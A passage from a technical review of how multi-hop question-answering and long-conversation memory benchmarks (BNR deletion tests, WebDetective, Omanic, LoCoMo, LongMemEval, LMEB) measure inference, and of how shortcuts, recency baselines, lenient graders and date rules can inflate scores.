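| The same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Invented names and split facts raised BNR by 35 points but lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points. No model could have memorised the invented facts, so prior knowledge probably explains much of why BNR was originally low. Both changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

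The false paths added another 33 points. A model that loses one hop can often still guess the answer if the text contains only one museum connected with the invented people, but a false path adds a wrong museum that it might choose instead. The older models often chose wrongly even when all the evidence was there. This shows that the new questions are harder, but not that those models had relied on shortcuts in the old ones.

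### What does a high BNR mean?

A BNR of 94.4% is good evidence that the current models' right answers depend on the text. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a false path can raise BNR by itself. Once the sentence about Evan's son is deleted, the nephew's path may be the only complete one left, and a model that follows it gets the question wrong. The deletion then tests how the model behaves with a misleading text, which may differ from how it behaves with the full one.

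Accuracy with the full text is more informative here. A model that ignored the difference between a son and a nephew would have to guess between at least two museums, so it would be right about half the time or less. The current models averaged 82.8% with both kinds of false path in the text, so they must usually have used the details that distinguish the right path. On the larger set of 790 questions, about two thirds of their wrong answers were the exact endpoints of false paths.

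Even so, matching could be enough for each step. If the question and the text both use the word "son", a program could look up "Evan Hale" and "son" to find *Winter Letters*, then look up that title to find the museum. Its BNR would be 100%, but it would never have to supply an unstated fact.

This limits what BNR can show about implicit inference. The text about Lenna states only that she was at Big Ben. Without that sentence, a system that infers her country and one that matches her name would both fail, so both would have a BNR of 100%. Nobody can delete the hop from Big Ben to the UK, because it isn't in the text. Changing the landmark, as in the version with an exhibition in Oslo, tests that hop better. Invented names remove the need for general knowledge, which landmark items depend on.

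#### Longer documents

Tao and colleagues applied the same method to questions from FRAMES, a set that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 81 questions, the models scored about 98% before the rebuild, but BNR was only 7–8%. The rebuild raised BNR to 89–90%. They also wrote 216 new questions about invented facts and scattered the evidence through documents of up to 575,000 tokens. On these questions, BNR for three models was between 96.5% and 98.1%.

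Models' scores differ much more on the new long-document questions than on the LongBench v2 questions whose style Tao and colleagues followed. In multiple-choice form, the gap between the best and worst of sixteen models was 13.9 points on LongBench v2 and 59.2 points on the new questions. When models had to write the answer, Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% and Kimi K2.6 averaged 26.1%. A wide gap helps rank models, but it doesn't show that they differ in reasoning, because they also have to find the scattered evidence. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tested five language models on other multi-hop questions and found that accuracy dropped to the level of the least visible piece of evidence. Telling the models where to look improved accuracy by up to 11.49%, so part of the difficulty was finding the facts.

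#### Noticing that a hop is missing

After a deletion, the best response is often to say that the text doesn't contain the answer, but BNR scores such a refusal the same as a confident mistake. A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one hop. A model earns points only if it identifies which copy it can answer, so a system that skips the missing hop and answers both copies earns none for that pair.

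Current models are poor at stopping when one step of a multi-hop question is faulty. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 multi-hop questions for *HopRefusalBench*, each with one step that has no answer, rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary context. They gave ten models a search tool and no instruction to refuse. The best model declined, corrected the premise or asked for clarification for the right reason in 42.9% of cases. All ten did better when the faulty step came last than when it came earlier and left further steps for the model to continue with.

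### Questions that give away the route

A question can require every hop and still specify which hops to take. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) contrasts "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" with "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The answer to both is Graham Cornes, an Australian former footballer. The long question specifies each step, while the short one leaves the model to discover that the brother's page is a useful place to start. A question can also reveal too much by describing the answer, for example as a radio presenter and former footballer whose wife stood for parliament. The model can then search for someone who fits the description without following any chain.

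The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 short questions of the Kane Cornes kind and a modified copy of Wikipedia, with names masked so that a search agent can discover each person or thing only by visiting the previous page in the chain. A question was kept only if a language model, Qwen3-235B, failed to answer it without evidence, answered it with all the evidence, and failed whenever one piece was missing. This is close to requiring a BNR of 100%, but only for that model, and a newer one may already know the answers. REALHOP's 94.4% is more informative in this respect, because its questions weren't selected based on their deletion results.

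WebDetective accounts for prior knowledge more carefully than a simple deletion test does. If an agent never visits the page about Kane's brother, the benchmark tests separately whether it can name him, and counts the fact as available if it can. It also accepts other routes to the answer when the pages the agent visited contain enough evidence. It scores separately whether the agent had the necessary facts, whether it used them, and whether it declined to answer when it lacked them. Across 25 models, a common failure was having enough evidence but not giving the right answer.

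The Kane Cornes question also requires a kind of implicit inference that REALHOP lacks. The agent has to supply the rules that brothers usually share a father and that a stepmother's husband is usually the father. Half-brothers can have different fathers, so the chain makes the answer probable but doesn't prove it.

### Checking each step

Asking about each step separately can show where a model fails. When Bhuiya and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, the model answered 10.7% of the questions correctly while getting at least one of the two steps wrong, which suggests shortcuts or luck. On another 25%, it got both steps right and the full question wrong, so it had the facts but failed to combine them.

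*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended this check to 967 four-hop questions with a reviewed answer for every step. One question requires finding the author of the play *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw), his citizenship (Irish), the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people (35), and the Irish party that began that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

Models that answered all four steps correctly when asked separately still got the whole question right only about 60% of the time if they had to answer directly. Each question had four options, so if models guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked it out only about 47% of the time. Writing out their reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference when three of the four steps were wrong, because the models lacked the facts they needed to combine.

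Even when Gu and colleagues gave models the correct answers to the earlier steps, the last step was the hardest, with an error rate of about 28%. The rate rose to 33% when models had to rely on their own earlier answers. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps therefore explain only a small part of the errors on the last step.

Correct answers to separate steps don't prove that a model takes those steps when it sees the whole question. In the *Candida* example, all four options (Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin) are Irish parties, so a model can skip Shaw and his citizenship, calculate 1968 − 35 = 1933, and choose the party founded in that year.

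## Do questions about dates and events in long conversations test inference?

In conversation, people usually write "yesterday" or "next month" rather than a full date, so the reader has to work out the date from when the message was sent. As with the hop from Big Ben to the UK, researchers can't test this step by deleting it. But software can sometimes skip the step or do it by rule, and then a correct answer is weak evidence that a model inferred anything.

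### One date, step by step

LoCoMo is a widely used set of questions about long conversations between two people. One question is "When is Melanie planning on going camping?" On 25 May 2023, Melanie wrote, "We're thinking about going camping next month". The answer is June 2023.

| Step | In this item | What can do it without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mention | Melanie's message about camping | Keyword search for "Melanie", "going" and "camping" |
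| Find the date it is anchored to | 25 May 2023 | Looking up the timestamp |
| Read the expression | "Next month" means one month later | A rule-based date parser |
| Count | One month after May 2023 is June 2023 | The same parser |
| Compare with the question | The question asks for a date | Copying the parser's result |

This works because the question names the event and asks for the date. If the question instead were "What was Melanie planning to do in June 2023?", the system would have to work out which month "next month" meant before it could find the message. The message doesn't contain "June", and a filter for messages sent in June would exclude it. ImpliRet's date items are of this harder kind, and most also include a decoy dated the day the question asks about.

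Rules can't always settle a date. On Wednesday 10 May, "last Monday" could mean 8 May or 1 May. If Melanie goes camping three times, answering a question about a trip requires deciding which one it refers to. And if she writes "the week after my sister's wedding", the date depends on the wedding's date, which may be in a different message.

### What the benchmarks ask

LoCoMo has ten conversations, each with 19 to 32 sessions spread over several months. GPT-4 wrote them and people edited them. Of the 1,986 questions, researchers usually drop 446 that are unanswerable or misleading. The other 1,540 include 321 temporal questions.

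Most of the temporal questions seem to be of the easier kind. *PRISM* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that sorts questions by type, and 82.6% of the temporal ones contained a trigger such as "when", "before" or "how long". The evidence for them was also no harder to find. PRISM's top five results included 78.1% of the evidence for temporal questions and 76.6% for questions about a single fact. So the date arithmetic in LoCoMo is probably done mostly after the search.

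LongMemEval has 500 questions, of which 133 are temporal. Each question is about its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. One asks how many weeks ago the user met an aunt and received a crystal chandelier. The chat that mentions the chandelier took place on 4 March 2023. If the user asks on 1 April, the answer is 28 days divided by seven, or four weeks. "Crystal chandelier" is a rare phrase, so keyword search will probably find the chat.

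*LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned these and other datasets into search tasks and tested 30 embedding models. One dataset, REALTALK, consists of real conversations over 21 days, with questions such as "When is Elise's first yoga class?" Another, TMD, reuses LoCoMo's conversations with different questions, such as "What did we chat about on May 8th?" The relevant documents for that question are the day's messages, including the greeting "Hey Mel! Good to see you! How have you been?", which is connected to the question only by its timestamp.

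The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100 for all the questions in each dataset, temporal or not. The rerankers reordered up to 100 messages that one of the smaller embedding models had found.

| Dataset | Lowest embedding model | Highest embedding model | Best reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 29.87 | 56.11 | 65.91 |
| LongMemEval | 47.06 | 81.69 | 89.54 |
| REALTALK | 33.55 | 48.64 | 57.13 |
| TMD | 17.06 | 33.94 | 58.79 |

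Zhao and colleagues report BM25's score only as an average over six dialogue datasets, including these four, so we can't tell how well it does on questions about dates. BM25 averaged 43.91, higher than two of the 30 embedding models but well below the best, which averaged 59.60.

BM25 did better on two datasets of events from stories and autobiographies, where it scored 66.11 and beat 21 of the 30 models. One question asks which company's bus a family took on 15 August 1969. The record to retrieve is stamped "1969-08-15", so keyword search can match "15" and "1969".

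#### Low scores without hard inference

TMD has the lowest scores, but its questions are probably the easiest to answer with fixed rules. Eleven of its twelve tasks only require finding messages from a certain date, period or session, and the questions follow fixed templates. Some questions use relative dates, such as "three days ago", but Zhao and colleagues add the current date to the question, so a program can calculate the date before searching and then filter messages by timestamp. If every message from the right period counts as relevant, as the published example suggests, the program would score 100 on those eleven tasks. Even if it scored zero on the twelfth, it would average 92.

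A system could do well on questions about "earlier today" or the last three days just by returning the most recent messages, so the embedding models' low scores on TMD are weak evidence about inference. A vector for "Hey Mel!" probably represents a greeting much more strongly than a date.

#### Exact matching with a model in charge

In another test on LoCoMo, Zhao and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash a search tool that finds only exact strings. The model chose the strings, read the results and searched again, for up to 12 or 16 turns. The table compares this method with one of the embedding models, used alone and with a reranker.

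| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 50.92 | 36.31 |
| Embedding model with reranker | 70.95 | 50.78 |
| Language model with exact string search | 75.94 | 58.52 |

Searching for exact words can thus often find the right messages, provided that the words are well chosen. As with the rewritten queries on BRIGHT, any inference happens in the language model. The method also used 80,300 tokens per single-hop question, about three times the 26,031 that Peng and colleagues count for an entire LoCoMo conversation.

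#### Training on meaningless strings

LongMemEval also has 78 questions about facts that changed, such as an address, where the correct answer is the latest value. A system can find all mentions by keyword and pick the newest.

*StateTree* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a similar routine, using records with random, meaningless keys scattered through conversations. The model had to follow a chain of keys, always choosing the record from the later session, until it reached a question about the conversation. This training improved a model's LongMemEval results by up to 23.6%, which suggests that looking things up and comparing timestamps accounts for part of the score. But the models also practised answering ordinary questions about the conversations, and later in training had to assemble the question from fragments, so the improvement can't be attributed to lookups alone.

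### Do LoCoMo's multi-hop questions need a link?

Peng and colleagues built PRISM to follow links between messages, such as one event causing another. When they turned this feature off, the system found exactly the same candidate messages for 1,536 of the 1,540 questions. To find out why, they randomly sampled 50 of LoCoMo's 282 multi-hop questions, and two annotators checked how each piece of evidence related to the question.

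In 36 of the 50 questions (72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%), every piece of evidence shared a name or a topic word with the question. A system could in principle find each piece separately, without using one to reach the next. Only three questions (6%, with an interval of 2.1% to 16.5%) needed a true bridge, in which two pieces of evidence are connected only through something the question doesn't mention. At least eleven fell into neither group.

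In a conversation between two people, though, many messages concern the person in the question, so a shared name doesn't mean that a search will rank the right message highly. PRISM's top five results included only 45.6% of the evidence for multi-hop questions. The memory system in *MemFit* (Piehl and Ye, 2026), which combines keyword search, vectors and a reranker, retrieved at least one piece of evidence for 81.2% of these questions but every piece for only 26.2%.

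PRISM's design may also explain why its links between events made no difference. The system favors routes to a message that have low weights. By default, a link between events has a weight of 0.90, while a step from a fact to the message that contains it has a weight of 0.02. The system may therefore rarely use the links, even when a question requires them.

Peng and colleagues also counted the pieces of evidence listed for each of the 1,540 questions, and 73.4% of the questions have only one. That figure may be slightly high, because about 2% of the entries join several messages but count as one piece. Questions with one piece of evidence can still require implicit inference, even though they can't require linking messages. The camping question, for example, needs only one message, but answering it depends on working out which month "next month" refers to.

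### Baselines that ignore the content

On LoCoMo, where conversations have about 588 messages each, ranking messages at random would score about 1 out of 100, so chance explains very little of a system's score. Another useful baseline returns the most recent messages, regardless of their content.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both baselines on ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. Each item is a user's message, and the system has to find the earlier messages needed for a good reply. For items that depend on something outside the current thread, the figures below show how often a needed message was in the top five results.

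| Method | Items that need something distant | Of these, items where the reply uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Most recent messages | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| BM25 | 24.8% | 34.7% |

BM25 therefore does far better than chance or recency on the distant items, though it still misses three quarters of them. When Behnam and colleagues pooled all 1,477 items that need any earlier message, recency did better than BM25. The most recent messages included a needed one for 95.9% of items, while BM25 found one for only 23.6%. Judged by the pooled scores alone, a system that keeps the last five messages might seem to have a nearly perfect memory.

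Even the pooled figure of 95.9% overstates how well recency does. The current thread is enough for only 72.6% of the pooled items. If recency found all of those and 2.2% of the rest, it would score 73.2%. The 95.9% must therefore also count distant items where recency found a needed message in the current thread but missed the distant one.

The task here is to write replies, not to answer questions about dates, so the results don't show how well recency would do on LoCoMo or LongMemEval. They do show that benchmark questions are unusual, since only 3.4% of users' messages in a random sample depended on anything outside the current thread. Behnam and colleagues observe that questions written for a test share more words with their evidence than real messages do, which makes keyword search look better on the test than in use. Their BM25 scores may be distorted too, because a model reworded every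 message to protect users' privacy.

### Answers that are off by one

LongMemEval uses a language model to grade answers. For temporal questions, the model's instructions are to accept a number of days, weeks or months that is off by one. This makes sense for days, because 4 March to 1 April is 28 days, or 29 if both ends count.

The allowance is more generous for answers in weeks. For the chandelier question, the judge would accept three, four or five weeks. If the right answers were spread evenly from one to eight weeks, a system that always said "four weeks" would score 37.5% with the allowance and 12.5% without it.

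The allowance also lets a system ignore some relative dates. Suppose a user writes "I saw my aunt yesterday" on 10 May and asks on 20 May how many days ago that was. The answer is eleven. A system that ignores "yesterday" and counts from the message's timestamp gets ten, which the judge accepts. The same happens with "last week" when the answer is in weeks, and with "last month" when it is in months. Only a longer interval, such as "three weeks ago", distinguishes a system that reads the expression from one that uses only the timestamp.

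The rule can affect at most 127 of the 500 questions, because six of the 133 temporal questions are unanswerable. In practice it affects fewer, since some of the 127 ask about the order of events. If it changed a tenth of the 127 from wrong to right, the overall score would rise by about 2.5 points, much more than some reported differences between systems. MemFit, for example, scored 64.60% and its closest rival, LightMem, 64.29%, a gap of fewer than two questions. Publishing both a strict and a lenient score would show how many answers were off by one.

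Scoring on LoCoMo can hide the same mistake. Piehl and Ye report F1 scores, which give partial credit for matching words. If the right answer is "7 May 2023", the wrong answer "8 May 2023" matches two of the three words and scores 67%. A system that always answered one day late could therefore score about the same as MemFit, whose F1 on temporal questions was between 58.9% and 66.1%, depending on the language model.

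Language-model judges avoid this problem, but their instructions differ. Peng and colleagues told theirs to accept partial answers if they are accurate, so it might accept "May 2023" when the correct answer is "7 May 2023". Piehl and Ye told theirs to reject an answer that omits a required part. The two sets of scores on temporal questions therefore aren't directly comparable.

### When rules do the arithmetic

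MemFit resolves dates before the language model sees them. Python rules add the calendar date after each relative expression, as in "yesterday (7 May 2023)", and the prompt instructs the model to use the date in parentheses as written. On LongMemEval, the rules also add the time between each message and the question. In the chandelier example, the model would be given the 28-day gap and would only have to divide by seven to get the number of weeks.

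Using rules is sensible because they take little compute and don't make subtraction errors. But because the rules do the reading and counting, a correct answer from MemFit mainly shows that the system found the right message and that the model could copy a date.

The published scores, which are F1 scores for MemFit and SimpleMem, don't show how much the rules help. SimpleMem uses a language model to compress the conversation before storing it.

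| Language model | Temporal, MemFit | Temporal, SimpleMem | Single-hop, MemFit | Single-hop, SimpleMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.05 | 58.62 | 64.56 | 51.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.93 | 39.14 | 63.88 | 38.00 |

MemFit's lead on temporal questions grows from 7 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 20 with Gemma, a weaker model. Its lead on single-hop questions grows by the same amount, from 13 points to 26. Most single-hop questions don't ask for a date, so something besides the date rules must help weaker models, perhaps that MemFit stores the original messages instead of summaries. Piehl and Ye removed several parts of the system one at a time, but not the date rules. Running MemFit without those rules would show how well the model resolves dates by itself.

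PRISM leaves the arithmetic to language models but gives them a lot of help. When it stores a conversation, it has a model convert expressions such as "last week" into calendar dates. Its answer prompt then tells the model to find the date of the conversation, find the relative expression, calculate the date and state it. The prompt also defines "yesterday" as the conversation date minus one day and the ambiguous "last Saturday" as the most recent Saturday.

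Even with these instructions, GPT-4o-mini answered only 56.2% of the temporal questions correctly when it read the whole conversation. With about 2,000 tokens selected by PRISM, it answered 78.8% correctly. A shorter text is easier to search, but PRISM also supplies summaries written when the conversation was stored, and these may already contain the calculated dates. GPT-5.5 scored 87.9% with the same selection, so some of GPT-4o-mini's errors came from how it used the selected text.

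### Errors in the labels

Scores on all these questions also depend on the answer key. LongMemEval now has an official cleaned version, which both MemFit and LMEB use, so scores on the original release may not be comparable with newer ones.

Zhao and colleagues checked LMEB's relevance labels with GPT-5.6 and by hand, reading up to 100 pairs of questions and messages per dataset, and judged them reliable. But they checked only messages already marked as relevant, which would not reveal relevant messages that nobody had marked or wrong dates in the answer key. If the key gives 1 May for "last Monday" and a model answers 8 May, the model loses the point for interpreting the phrase differently, even if its arithmetic is correct.
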